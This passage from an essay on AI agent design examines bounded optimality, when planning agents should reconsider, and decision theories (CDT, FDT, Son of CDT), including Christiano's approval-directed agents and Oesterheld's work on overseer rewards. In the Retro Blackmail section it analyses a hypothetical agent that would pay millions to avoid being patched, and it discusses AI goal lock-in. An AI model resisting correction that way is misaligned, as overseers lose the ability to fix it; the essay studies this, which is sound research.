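Strict bounded optimality is hard to achieve with a larger range of possible programs, so they define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V* be the lowest value that a program gets in any environment of that complexity. A program meets the standard if there is a fixed number k such that, for all sufficiently large n,

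V*(program, machine k times as fast, n) ≥ V*(any other program, original machine, n)

Such a program is basically sound and needs only a faster computer. The standard is useful only if k is fairly small, since nobody can supply a computer 10⁵⁰ times as fast.

Extra speed can also make up for some ignorance about the environment. A designer who doesn't know the deadline can have the machine run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the deadline is t seconds, where t is at least 1. One of these programs was designed for at least t seconds but less than 2t, and together with the earlier ones it takes less than 4t seconds. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes it in time, and does at least as well as the original machine would have with a program designed for that exact deadline. This works because the deadline affects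 only how long the machine has, not which actions are better than others.

### What the builder has to foresee

The designer may also be wrong about which actions are good, and extra speed doesn't help with that. The computer scientist Sanmay Das considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design, but he points out that it isn't obvious which problems a designer should expect her agent to face. He adds that even if she knew, she usually couldn't design a provably bounded-optimal agent, because the design problem is intractable.

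The second problem is less serious in practice. A designer can spend months working out a rule that her machine will apply in a millisecond, and a good rule is useful even if she can't prove that it is the best. The first problem is harder to avoid. Suppose she thinks each second of delay is equally likely to lose the machine 1 or 0.2. The fixed rule earns 7 either way, and the deliberator averages 6.4. A program that checks the loss per second and deliberates only if it is below 0.5 averages 7.9. This check is a single extra instruction, with no probabilities or utilities in it. But the designer had to foresee that the loss might vary and give the machine a way to measure it. If the option that the rule picks falls in value from 7 to 2, and the machine has no check for this, it will still use the rule whenever the loss is 0.5 or more per second, and earn 2 when deliberating would have earned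 4.

A table of responses also grows quickly as the agent has to consider more information. The farm controller needed four entries, but a controller with 30 yes-or-no readings would need more than a billion. If the right response depended on the soil and forecast over the past ten days, even the farm controller would need 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 entries.

Tables have this problem, but some other machines that don't calculate avoid it. The single instruction "water unless the soil is moist and rain is forecast" covers all four of the farm's situations, and a policy learned by reinforcement can cover far more situations than anyone could list. Short rules work when similar situations call for similar responses. When similar situations call for different responses, a model with probabilities and utilities may be the most compact way to store the right ones, because a few numbers can determine all of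 them.

The designer can also let a machine learn its procedures from experience, and Russell and Subramanian give a guarantee for this case. Suppose every learned procedure comes within 0.1 of the best possible one with the same running time, and every estimate of a procedure's quality is accurate to within 0.05. Then, with high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 (in general, ε + 2ε_q). The guarantee assumes that future episodes resemble the ones the machine learned from, an assumption they consider too restrictive. They expect that an agent whose program is too small for its environment will have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

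Change is also a problem for machines that plan. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must find its way each day from its home, through barriers, to food. The barriers and the food may move overnight, and the agent is unsure of its location. A map that was accurate yesterday can send it into a barrier today, so a planner's success in such a world also depends on how well its designer anticipated the changes.

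### How often to reconsider a plan

An agent that plans must decide when to stop following its plan and think again. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this question in a variant of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points by filling them. They compared a "cautious" agent that reconsidered its plan at every tick, an agent that reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks, and a "bold" agent that reconsidered only after finishing its plan. Cariani reports that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly and that the cautious agent did best when it changed very fast.

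The advantage of caution must also depend on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is 10 steps away and, if it disappears, does so after 5 steps. A stubborn agent then keeps walking for 5 useless steps. A cautious agent notices at once, but by then it has replanned 4 times needlessly. If the hole stays, it replans 9 times needlessly. The table shows the average time each agent wastes, in steps, ignoring any change in the world while the agent is planning.

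| Agent | Hole disappears on 10% of trips | Hole disappears on 80% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| stubborn | 0.5 | 4 |
| cautious, planning takes 0.1 steps | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| cautious, planning takes 2 steps | 17 | 10 |

The cautious agent does better only if the world changes fast and planning takes little time. An agent that checked whether the hole was still there, and replanned only if it was gone, would waste almost nothing whether the world changed quickly or slowly.

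Cariani's own proposal is a more general version of this quick check. It builds on a design that Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack based on Bratman's philosophy of intention. Their agent normally ignores options that conflict with its plans. Someone who has booked a trip to see a Broadway musical doesn't keep comparing it with everything else she could do that weekend. But if one of her favourite artists announces a concert elsewhere, she may want to reconsider. The design therefore includes a *filter override*, which lets some conflicting options through for full consideration.

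Bratman and his colleagues didn't say how the override should work, except that it must take less computation than deliberation. Pollack and Ringuette, who created Tileworld, had their agent reconsider when a new hole was worth sufficiently more points than its current target. Cariani objects that this is too closely tied to one task. An agent that needs only one more point to reach its goal should be interested in a nearby 1-point hole. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would solve this, but it would take almost as much work as deliberating.

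Cariani suggests comparing individual factors that affect desirability and that the agent knows at little or no cost. It should reconsider if, for at least one such factor d,

d(alternative) − d(current plan) > threshold for d

Suppose an agent is on its way to a 5-point hole 10 steps away, and its thresholds are 3 points and 6 steps. It ignores a new 6-point hole 9 steps away. It reconsiders for a 9-point hole, or for a 4-point hole only 2 steps away. It may still keep its original plan after reconsidering, for instance if the 9-point hole is 40 steps away.

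Cariani accepts that the test will make mistakes, because a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Some of these mistakes look avoidable, though. For example, the agent would ignore a 7-point hole 5 steps away because it is only 2 points better and 5 steps nearer than the current target, even though it offers 1.4 points per step and the current target offers only 0.5. A designer could add points per step as another factor, but would have to think of it in advance. Cariani says the proposal still needs testing in simulations.

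Other researchers describe reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning, in the spirit of metalevel rationality, but Cariani is sceptical. In one such model, the agent compares the distance to its target with a figure based on its average distance from the rest of the board and the number of new holes. Cariani sees this as a simple test of the environment and thinks calling it a comparison of expected desirabilities adds nothing.

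His account supports leaving decision theory out of the choice of *when* to think, but not leaving it out altogether, since he assumes that the agent compares expected values once it deliberates. He also grants that a machine with enough computing power for its task doesn't need a separate filter. But he doubts that deliberation will take little computation in open-ended activities, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation.

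### Changing what the agent wants

Less calculation sometimes also helps an agent when others respond to its choices. If two perfect reasoners play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Neither gains by cooperating in the last round, so neither gains by cooperating in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are instead simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

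In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz instead proposes changing the agent's preferences and keeping CDT as its decision rule, as with the victim whose pride protects her from blackmail.

Schwarz applies the same idea to a prisoner's dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. Each gets 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. The table gives Twinky's sentence first and her clone's second.

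| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Twinky confesses | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

A Twinky who cares only about herself saves 1 year by confessing if her clone stays silent and 5 years if her clone confesses. Under CDT she confesses, her clone does the same, and they serve 5 years each. Under FDT even a selfish Twinky stays silent, because her clone decides the same way she does.

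Now suppose she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so she wants to minimise the total. If her clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is therefore only *weakly* dominant (never worse and sometimes better), although Schwarz calls it dominant without that qualification. If Twinky were certain that her clone would confess, she would have no reason to prefer either option. If she thinks there is any chance that her clone will stay silent, then under CDT she should stay silent, and a clone with the same preferences and beliefs will do the same.

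The less she cares about her clone, the more confident she must be that the clone will stay silent before she should stay silent herself. If she gives her clone's years in prison half the weight of her own, she should stay silent as long as she thinks the clone is more than about 42% likely to stay silent. If she gives them less than a ninth of the weight, she should confess whatever she expects the clone to do.

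Concern for others doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where nobody else's welfare is at stake, and Schwarz admits that his caring agent would still take both boxes. A designer who expected her machine to meet the predictor could also make it dislike taking the transparent box as much as losing $2,000. The machine would then take only the opaque box under CDT, and would earn $979,000 more on average than an ordinary CDT agent. But it would also turn down $1,000 whenever someone offered it the transparent box without a predictor. The dislike is worth adding only if more than about one in 980 offers of the transparent box comes from a predictor.

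Added preferences can do harm in situations the designer didn't have in mind. If the sentence for staying silent alone were 9 years instead of 10, a Twinky who cared about the other prisoner as much as herself would stay silent even beside a selfish stranger who she knew would confess. She would serve all 9 years herself, because that total is lower than the 10 years the two would serve if both confessed. An FDT agent that cared only about itself would confess, since the stranger's choice doesn't depend on how the agent decides.

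Pride has a similar drawback when a machine acts for a client. The machine's working preferences don't have to match hers, since she can judge it by how much money it saves her. In the earlier example of a $10,000 demand backed by a $100,000 threat, pride would save the client $8,900 on average for each potential blackmailer. But suppose a creditor asks for $10,000 she really owes, and going to court would cost her $100,000. If the machine mistakes the demand for blackmail and refuses to pay, she loses $90,000 more than if it had paid. She benefits from its pride only if it meets more than about ten potential blackmailers for every debt it mistakes for blackmail.

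## Leaving decision theory to the system, and whether it would correct a flawed rule

A designer who gives her machine pride or a fixed rule has to foresee where it will help and where it will do harm. She takes a similar risk if she picks a decision theory, since philosophers still disagree about which is correct. Some researchers therefore suggest leaving the question to the machine. It could estimate what people would conclude if they thought about the question long enough, or it could start with an imperfect rule and improve it.

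### Judging acts instead of defining their value

Paul Christiano proposes that the machine estimate our conclusions in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a website that collected explanations of mathematics and AI safety. He starts from a standard way of describing what someone wants from a powerful AI. Let U(w) be how good she would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the act a with the highest value of

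E[U(w) | do(a)]

which is the value she can expect if the AI does a. But somebody still has to decide what "do(a)" means, which is where CDT, EDT and FDT disagree, and how probable each world is. Christiano avoids both questions by having her judge acts instead of worlds:

U′(a) = how good she would judge the act a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI takes the act with the highest expected U′. Its designer doesn't have to define the expected value of an act, because the reflection would determine that too. Until the AI knows what the outcome of the reflection would be, it treats that outcome as one more uncertain fact.

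Suppose such an AI faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. It thinks there is a 30% chance that reflection would lead its designer to value acts as EDT does, and a 70% chance that she would value them as CDT does. In the first case she would rate one-boxing $979,000 higher than two-boxing, and in the second $1,000 lower. One-boxing's expected rating is therefore higher by 0.3 × $979,000 − 0.7 × $1,000 = $293,000. The AI would take one box even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that she would value acts as EDT does.

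The result depends on how she expresses her verdict. If she rated the correct act 1 and the other 0, the AI would take both boxes, because it thinks she would probably accept CDT. Christiano describes this danger in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a companion essay. In his example, an AI thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under it, and that the person who rates its acts knows whether the bridge is safe. If that person rates the best act 1 and all others 0, the AI drives across, because doing so has an expected rating of 0.99. Christiano recommends ratings that reflect how much is at stake, and low ratings for taking a risk without knowing that it is safe.

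Christiano admits that indirect decision theory feels like a cheat, but he thinks it isn't one. It lets the designer avoid committing to one definition of an act's expected value, which might be wrong. It doesn't spare the AI any computation, because predicting how she would judge an act usually requires predicting what the act would lead to, which is about as hard as evaluating the original formula. The designer's imagined reflection must also be able to understand those consequences, but Christiano argues that it need only be as wise as the AI. If the AI can foresee neither an act's benefit nor that she would like the act, her greater wisdom doesn't change what the AI does.

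Christiano thinks a very capable AI probably won't evaluate every possible act and take the best. It will have to decide what to think about, and it may combine rules of thumb with components that pursue their own goals. Maximising expected U might be a useful principle for organising such a system, and he isn't sure that U′ could replace U in that role. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, because the theory might help explain how the parts of a system come to pursue a goal together. But he still thinks the case for studying it is weaker than people often assume.

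### Agents that seek approval

Christiano's *approval-directed agent* applies the same idea on a smaller scale. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available act if he considered it at length, and takes the act with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything, and Arthur can estimate in a millisecond how Hugh would rate an act after hours of thought. Christiano calls the wider class of such agents *act-based* because they aim to do what a person would want them to do now and have no long-term goals of their own.

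Christiano prefers approval-directed agents mainly to avoid "lock-in." An AI built to pursue the wrong goal may never correct the mistake, since correcting it wouldn't serve that goal. He thinks a bad decision theory could persist in the same way. In his example of an approval-directed agent, Arthur is the AI and Hugh is the human overseer. Arthur will look for flaws in his own decision procedure, and change it, if Hugh would approve of each step.

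Hugh's limits also limit Arthur, who acts only when an act looks good to both of them. He will pass over a brilliant chess move if Hugh could think for hours and still not see the point of it. Arthur might also pursue goals internally, for example by running a calculation because it will help him predict Hugh. Christiano suggests that approval could govern these internal steps too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. But approval can't govern every step, because working out what Hugh would approve of also takes steps, and Arthur has to carry out some of them simply because they come next in his program. Christiano says his most important open question is probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed parts.

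### Whose theory settles the agent's behaviour

Arthur still needs a decision rule to find the act with the best rating. If his rule is CDT and Hugh accepts EDT, it isn't obvious which rule will determine what Arthur does in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld's (2019) *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* shows that this depends on what the overseer sees before giving the reward.

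He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows and rewards each act with her estimate of the utility U it brought about. Let o be whatever she has observed of the results. She can calculate the reward in two ways:

- following EDT: E[U | a, o], her estimate after learning that the agent did a
- following CDT: E[U | do(a), o], her estimate when she imagines someone setting the act to a from outside

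The agent has the same choice when it estimates its reward R. Under EDT it maximises E[R | a], and under CDT it maximises E[R | do(a)].

Oesterheld's example is a Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In one version, the overseer counts the agent's money before she rewards it. Once she has seen the money, she no longer needs to infer anything from the act, so both of her formulas give the amount she counted. The agent's expected reward is then its expected winnings:

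- EDT agent: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for one box, and 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 for both
- CDT agent: $1,000 more for both boxes than for one, since it treats the contents of box B as fixed

The EDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both, whatever theory the overseer accepts.

In the other version, someone secretly invests the winnings on the overseer's behalf, and she sees only how many boxes the agent took. An overseer who follows EDT gives a reward of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. The agent's act causes her to give that reward, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer who follows CDT and thinks box B is 50% likely to be full gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an EDT agent takes both. The prediction no longer matters to the agent's calculation, because the reward depends only on how many boxes the agent takes.

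| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer follows EDT | Overseer follows CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| the money | EDT | one box | one box |
| the money | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| only the act | EDT | one box | both boxes |
| only the act | CDT | one box | both boxes |

An overseer who accepts CDT and sees only that an agent took both boxes will still agree that it probably earned little, and that $101,000 is the best estimate of its winnings. But if she bases her rewards on such estimates, she will train the agent to take one box. To get the behaviour she considers rational, she has to reward two-boxing with 501,000, a figure she knows is far too high.

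A designer who wants to leave decision theory to the overseer must have the overseer assign rewards before she sees the results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. Christiano intends his overseers to judge the act alone. An overseer who looks at both the act and its results can't rely on her own decision theory to determine what the agent does, and Oesterheld advises making sure that the agent shares it. His proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which theory existing learning algorithms follow.

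### How a CDT agent would rewrite itself

Oesterheld mentions in a footnote that a designer who doesn't want her AI to keep using CDT could leave the change to the AI. After all, choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, and an intelligent system should want to make it well. Soares and Fallenstein accept that it would want to, but they argue that the change a CDT agent would consider an improvement would fix only part of the problem.

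They consider an agent that is about to meet a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Events unfold in four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, the agent reasons that whatever it installs in itself will also be in the copy. If it commits to cooperating, it causes both to cooperate and gets 2. If it does nothing, both will defect and it gets 1. CDT therefore recommends that it stop using CDT. If the agent hasn't done so by step 3, CDT recommends the opposite. The other copy now exists and cooperates with some probability p that the agent can't influence. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent leaves itself as it is.

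The agent wants the same things at both steps, but at each step it counts only the effects its choice can still have, so its standard for ranking acts changes over time. An agent at step 1 can foresee this and will try to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent who rewrites itself at time t will install a rule that permanently judges acts by what they would have caused from the standpoint of t.

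In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent, like the engineer, gains by installing a one-boxer only if doing so can still influence the prediction. Arbital's *Son of CDT* (a common name for the successor) explains that the successor therefore takes one box if the predictor examines the successor's code, but both if she predicted its choice from the original agent's code. Any further agents it builds will keep the same cutoff between these two kinds of prediction, the moment when the original agent wrote the first new code.

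This rule treats a prediction as fixed unless the successor's creation affected what the predictor read. People often describe it as a rule that takes into account predictions made after the rewriting and ignores earlier ones, which is nearly right. The two descriptions differ when a predictor copies the old code before the rewriting and makes her forecast afterward. The successor would still treat that forecast as fixed, because she based it on the old code.

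### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to show how much this could cost. An AI researcher with a reputation for honesty has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code and can use it to predict what the AI will do. He also has a computer virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each. Once he releases it, the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself. Both of them know all this, and he takes the possible rewriting into account.

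The AI would do best to be the kind of system that uses this chance to commit itself to refusing. The researcher would see from the original code that it was going to do so, and would keep his virus to himself. But a CDT agent compares its options as follows:

| | Researcher has predicted payment and releases the virus | Researcher has predicted refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| agent stays willing to pay | loses $100 million | loses nothing |
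| agent commits itself to refusing | loses $150 million | loses nothing |

The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer change, so the agent treats the two columns as fixed. Committing itself to refuse never helps, and it costs $50 million if the virus arrives. So the agent stays willing to pay. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

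The agent would even pay to avoid being patched. If it is certain the researcher has predicted that it will pay, it expects that a patch making it refuse would lose it $50 million, so it would give up $49 million to prevent the patch. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that the researcher had made this prediction, it would still pay up to $25 million.

Considering the patch earlier wouldn't help, even on the agent's first day, before the researcher has stolen anything. He will still read the *original* code when he comes, and from the moment it starts running, the agent believes it can't influence what that code implies. Any successor it builds inherits this view and pays too. A version of CDT that chose whole policies instead of acts would also pay, as long as it evaluated the policies by their causal effects. A UDT agent accepts the patch because it reasons that the researcher's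 model of it will reach the same conclusion as it does.

The engineer who wrote the original code could have prevented the loss, because what she wrote affects what the researcher reads. Even if she accepts CDT, she has good reason to write an agent that refuses. She can't leave this repair to the agent, because it is too late once the agent starts to think.

It may be possible to solve this problem without giving up CDT. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that someone in Newcomb's problem should perhaps suspect that she is in a simulation the predictor is running to forecast her choice. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box B. The paper investigates whether reasonable beliefs of this kind could make CDT's choices match the best policy in Newcomb-like problems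 generally.

The same thought could protect the agent in Retro Blackmail, provided that it cares about the real agent's money. Accepting the patch saves the real agent $100 million if the agent deciding is the simulation, and costs at most $50 million if it is the real one. So the agent should accept if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is the simulation. But the researcher may never run a simulation that the agent could mistake for itself. If he instead proves from the code that the agent will pay, the agent has no such reason to suspect that it is a simulation.

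### Garfinkel and Bensinger on the successor

Bensinger considers Son of CDT an ugly theory, and illustrates this with a woman who adopts it at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote with a group of like-minded people. She will treat their choices as linked to hers and coordinate with them if they came to think alike during the summer after her 20th birthday, but not if they think alike because they grew up together and had the same teachers. Bensinger sees no principled reason to draw the line at her birthday. He adds that someone who has accepted this much of UDT might as well accept all of it.

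Garfinkel replied that the successor would ignore all these correlations, even recent ones. If a woman modifies only herself to take them into account, this doesn't cause the others to vote differently, so CDT gives her no reason to modify herself. He therefore didn't think the successor would be the patchwork Bensinger described. He also didn't see why a criterion should be judged by the elegance of the procedure it recommends.

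Whether Garfinkel or Bensinger is right depends on how the group came to agree. Suppose the woman plays the prisoner's dilemma above with a friend. If the two think alike because they both read the same book that summer, he will cooperate with some probability p whatever rule she has adopted. A rule of cooperating then earns her 2p and a rule of defecting earns 2p + 1, so Garfinkel is right that CDT recommends no change. But if the friend picks up her way of deciding with 90% probability, and otherwise does the opposite, a rule of cooperating earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a rule of defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so she should adopt the rule of cooperating, as Bensinger expects. A correlation that arises after the change matters to the successor only if the change helped produce it.

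### Would an improving system fix its own rule?

The early Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, imagined that powerful AI might begin as a "seed" program that repeatedly improved itself. Its researchers expected many of the seed's components to be flawed at first. Some people have since asked why its decision theory couldn't also start out flawed. They reason that if human researchers could notice that CDT makes an agent easy to exploit, a more intelligent system should notice it too and switch to a better theory.

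Michael Cohen defended a position like this in a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky. Cohen agreed with MIRI about almost everything else, but he put the chance above 99% that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would turn out well even if it started with CDT. He knew it wouldn't keep CDT for long, and he was willing to trust whatever decision theory it chose next.

Yudkowsky answered that decision theories have several stable end points. An agent that starts with CDT moves to Son of CDT, sees no reason to change further, and never arrives at FDT. In this respect a decision theory resembles a goal, since an agent with the wrong goal may get better at achieving it without ever adopting a different one.

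He illustrated the danger with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player follows FDT or a similar theory and refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent treats this refusal as a fact it can't change, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It could build a successor that never offers more than $5, but it expects the other player to keep refusing, leaving the successor with nothing, so it builds one that gives in. The other player refuses lower offers because it foresaw all of this.

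Cohen doubted that the successor would be so predictable, since the best one to build depends on which adversaries it is likely to meet. He also argued that the first very powerful AI could prevent any such opponent from arising. If it couldn't, he wouldn't count its creation as a success, whatever decision theory it used. Another participant pointed out that the opponent has to know the successor's history, so a successor that could hide its origins would be harder to exploit. These are good replies to an opponent that appears later and knows little, but they don't help against someone who already has the original code, like the researcher in Retro Blackmail.

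Yudkowsky conceded that a CDT agent might be good enough for a limited task, as long as it thought about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. He still thought its builders should understand the better theory, because they would need it to work out which restrictions to impose.

In a later discussion, one participant took the comparison with goals further and doubted that intelligent agents would converge on a single decision theory, since CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves differently. He suggested building AIs that avoid acts whose justification depends on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and that help people settle the question. Another participant thought decision theories might converge in groups, as beliefs do. Two people who start with different probabilities usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but someone who gives a hypothesis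 a probability of zero will never believe it. On that view, a designer needs only to choose a starting point in the right group, not to find the best theory herself.

Christiano has asked why an agent's choice of successor should need separate scrutiny. If we trust the agent's decisions, we should presumably trust this one too, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. Retro Blackmail is a partial answer, since a CDT agent could make excellent decisions about nearly everything and still choose a successor with the same flaw. Christiano accepts that a poor decision theory would do some harm. He thinks other problems in AI safety are more likely to be fatal, and that act-based designs largely avoid this one because the overseers can change their own minds.

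That defence relies on the overseers' reflection going well. In 2012 Yudkowsky objected to any plan for an AI to compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer themselves. He thought such questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, so builders couldn't tell whether they had specified the right computation. This objection applies less to Christiano's proposal than to most, since the procedure it specifies is the reflection people would otherwise have to do themselves. But Christiano warns that someone who thinks for a very long time may come to care less about the real world or decide that she is living in a simulation, and he prefers to ask what she would say after a few hours at her desk.

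Dai would rather have an AI spend its computing power on philosophy than on carrying out any particular decision theory, at least until it concludes from the philosophy that it should start. He worries less that it would settle on causal decision theory than that it would make a subtler mistake. For example, if an AI studies a rival for too long before committing itself, the rival has a reason to commit first to accepting only deals in its own favour. But if the AI commits too early, it may do so on the basis of poor reasoning. If several groups are building AIs, each has an incentive to cut short its own system's deliberation so that the system can commit before the others. Dai said he would like to avoid such a race but didn't know how.

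## When results depend on how an agent decides

In the race that Dai fears, a group whose AI thinks for a week can lose to a group whose AI thinks for an hour, even if both AIs would reach the same conclusion. This is a *procedure-dependent outcome*, a result that varies with how an agent decides even if the agent would do the same thing in every situation. If such outcomes are common, an engineer choosing between a calculating machine and a list of stored responses has to consider who will notice how her machine decides and how they will respond.

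### Four kinds of problem

Decision problems differ in what determines the payoff, U. In the table, π is the agent's policy, o is what it observes, c is the time, energy and memory it uses, and p is its program. The letter s stands for everything the agent's design doesn't affect, including the result of any coin toss.

| Kind of problem | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| act problem | U(π(o), s) | a bet on tomorrow's weather |
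| policy problem | U(π, s) | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes |
| resource problem | U(π, c, s) | a robot that runs on a battery |
| program problem | U(p, s) | an examiner who reads the code and fines certain methods |

In an act problem, the only response that affects the payoff is the one the agent actually gives. In a policy problem, the payoff can also depend on how the agent would respond to situations that never arise. Each kind includes the ones above it as special cases, because U can ignore some of its inputs, and because on a given machine the program determines both the policy and the resources. Demski's decision problems, which can call a procedure but cannot read its code, are act or policy problems.

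Russell and Subramanian would count delay as part of the policy. Counting time as a resource is simpler here, and it means that two programs have the same policy if they give the same responses.

### Programs with the same policy

Suppose programs p and q have the same policy π and face a policy problem. Whatever s turns out to be, each of them earns U(π, s). The probability of each s is also the same for both, because s includes only what the design doesn't affect. Their expected payoffs are therefore equal:

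sum over s of P(s) × U(π, s)

Act problems are a special case, so the result holds for them too. (If a program tosses coins, its policy gives the probability of each act. The result then holds as long as nobody can foresee one program's tosses better than the other's.)

Once the policy is right, an agent can't earn more in these problems by reasoning explicitly than by using stored responses. But the proof doesn't help anyone find the right policy, and it applies only if the two programs respond identically to every input. In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, when box B is empty, a machine that leaves the $1,000 only if box B is full behaves just like one that always takes both boxes. An engineer who tested them only with box B empty would think them equivalent, although the first earns $990,010 on average and the second $11,000.

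Sometimes an agent loses because of its policy, even though its reasoning seems to be the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. Under CDT, she treats his location as fixed. If she expects to stay, she thinks he will be in Damascus and wants to flee, but once she expects to flee, she wants to stay, so she may keep changing her mind until he arrives.

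Using a method proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, she can settle on a 50.05% chance of staying, where both options look equally good to her. She then flees 49.95% of the time and wastes $499.50 on average. She also refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give her a 50% chance of escaping Death, because she calculates that she already has that chance.

A machine with the single instruction "stay" would save the $499.50. But a machine that copied her probabilities from a table would waste as much as she does, and an agent that follows FDT also calculates, yet it stays in Damascus.

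### Why no program is best everywhere

For any program p, we can imagine an examiner who reads an agent's code and pays nothing if the code is p and $1 otherwise. In this problem p does worse than every other program, so no program is best in every program problem. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the same point about agents that learn from rewards. If the environment contains an agent's code, then for each agent some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

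The examiner could just as easily single out a list of stored responses, so the proof doesn't count against explicit reasoning in particular. An engineer who knew about the examiner could also escape by adding a line of code that does nothing. To punish everyone who uses a certain method, he would have to recognise the method however the programmer had written it. And the engineer needs only a program that is bounded-optimal for the environments she expects, not one that is best in every environment.

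No policy is best in every policy problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer gets nothing from her, whether or not it calculates. But programs with the same policy still get the same payoff in these problems.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who punishes agents for using FDT by giving them only bad options, while users of CDT get excellent ones. He writes that an engineer who expected to meet this person would be wise not to build an FDT agent. A reader replied that no decision theory can protect its users from such treatment, so the example can't count against FDT. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the engineer still has a reason not to build an FDT agent.

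She does have another remedy. She can work out for herself what FDT recommends and store the answers in the machine. Suppose that 90% of the machine's encounters are with Newcomb's predictor and 10% are with someone who fines users of FDT $1,000,000. The average earnings per encounter are:

- a machine that calculates by FDT: 0.9 × $990,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $791,000
- a machine that calculates by CDT: 0.9 × $11,000 = $9,900
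- a machine with the stored instruction "take box B only": 0.9 × $990,000 = $891,000

The stored instruction does best because the predictor responds to what the agent chooses, while the punisher responds to how it chooses. If the punisher instead fined everyone who took one box, the instruction would not protect the agent.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every setting. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Its followers usually do badly, but they would prosper if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is likewise rigged in favour of one-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet predictor rewards a method, while Newcomb's predictor rewards taking one box, however and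 for whatever reason people do it.

They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They don't claim to have proved that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, but they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses.

One policy can do at least as well as any other in every problem if the agent can always tell which problem it faces and its payoff in each problem depends only on what it would do there. A designer can then choose the best response to each problem without affecting the agent's results in the others. The mind reader who rewards two-boxers breaks the second condition, because she pays agents for what they would do in a different problem.

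Yudkowsky and Soares concede that fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while a follower of CDT may win. The problem seems to fit their definition of fairness because the payoff depends only on the act, but it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest instead testing how a follower of CDT does when he has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to convert problems this way in general.

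A designer who works out the best policy one response at a time can end up with a table that no machine could follow. Suppose an agent with two options reads the code of some program, and wins only if it does the opposite of what that program would do in the same position. The designer can fill in every response by working out what the program does and writing down the opposite. But no program can follow the finished table, because on reading its own code it would have to do the opposite of what it does. In that case, a program with a source of randomness that its copy doesn't share would win half the time.

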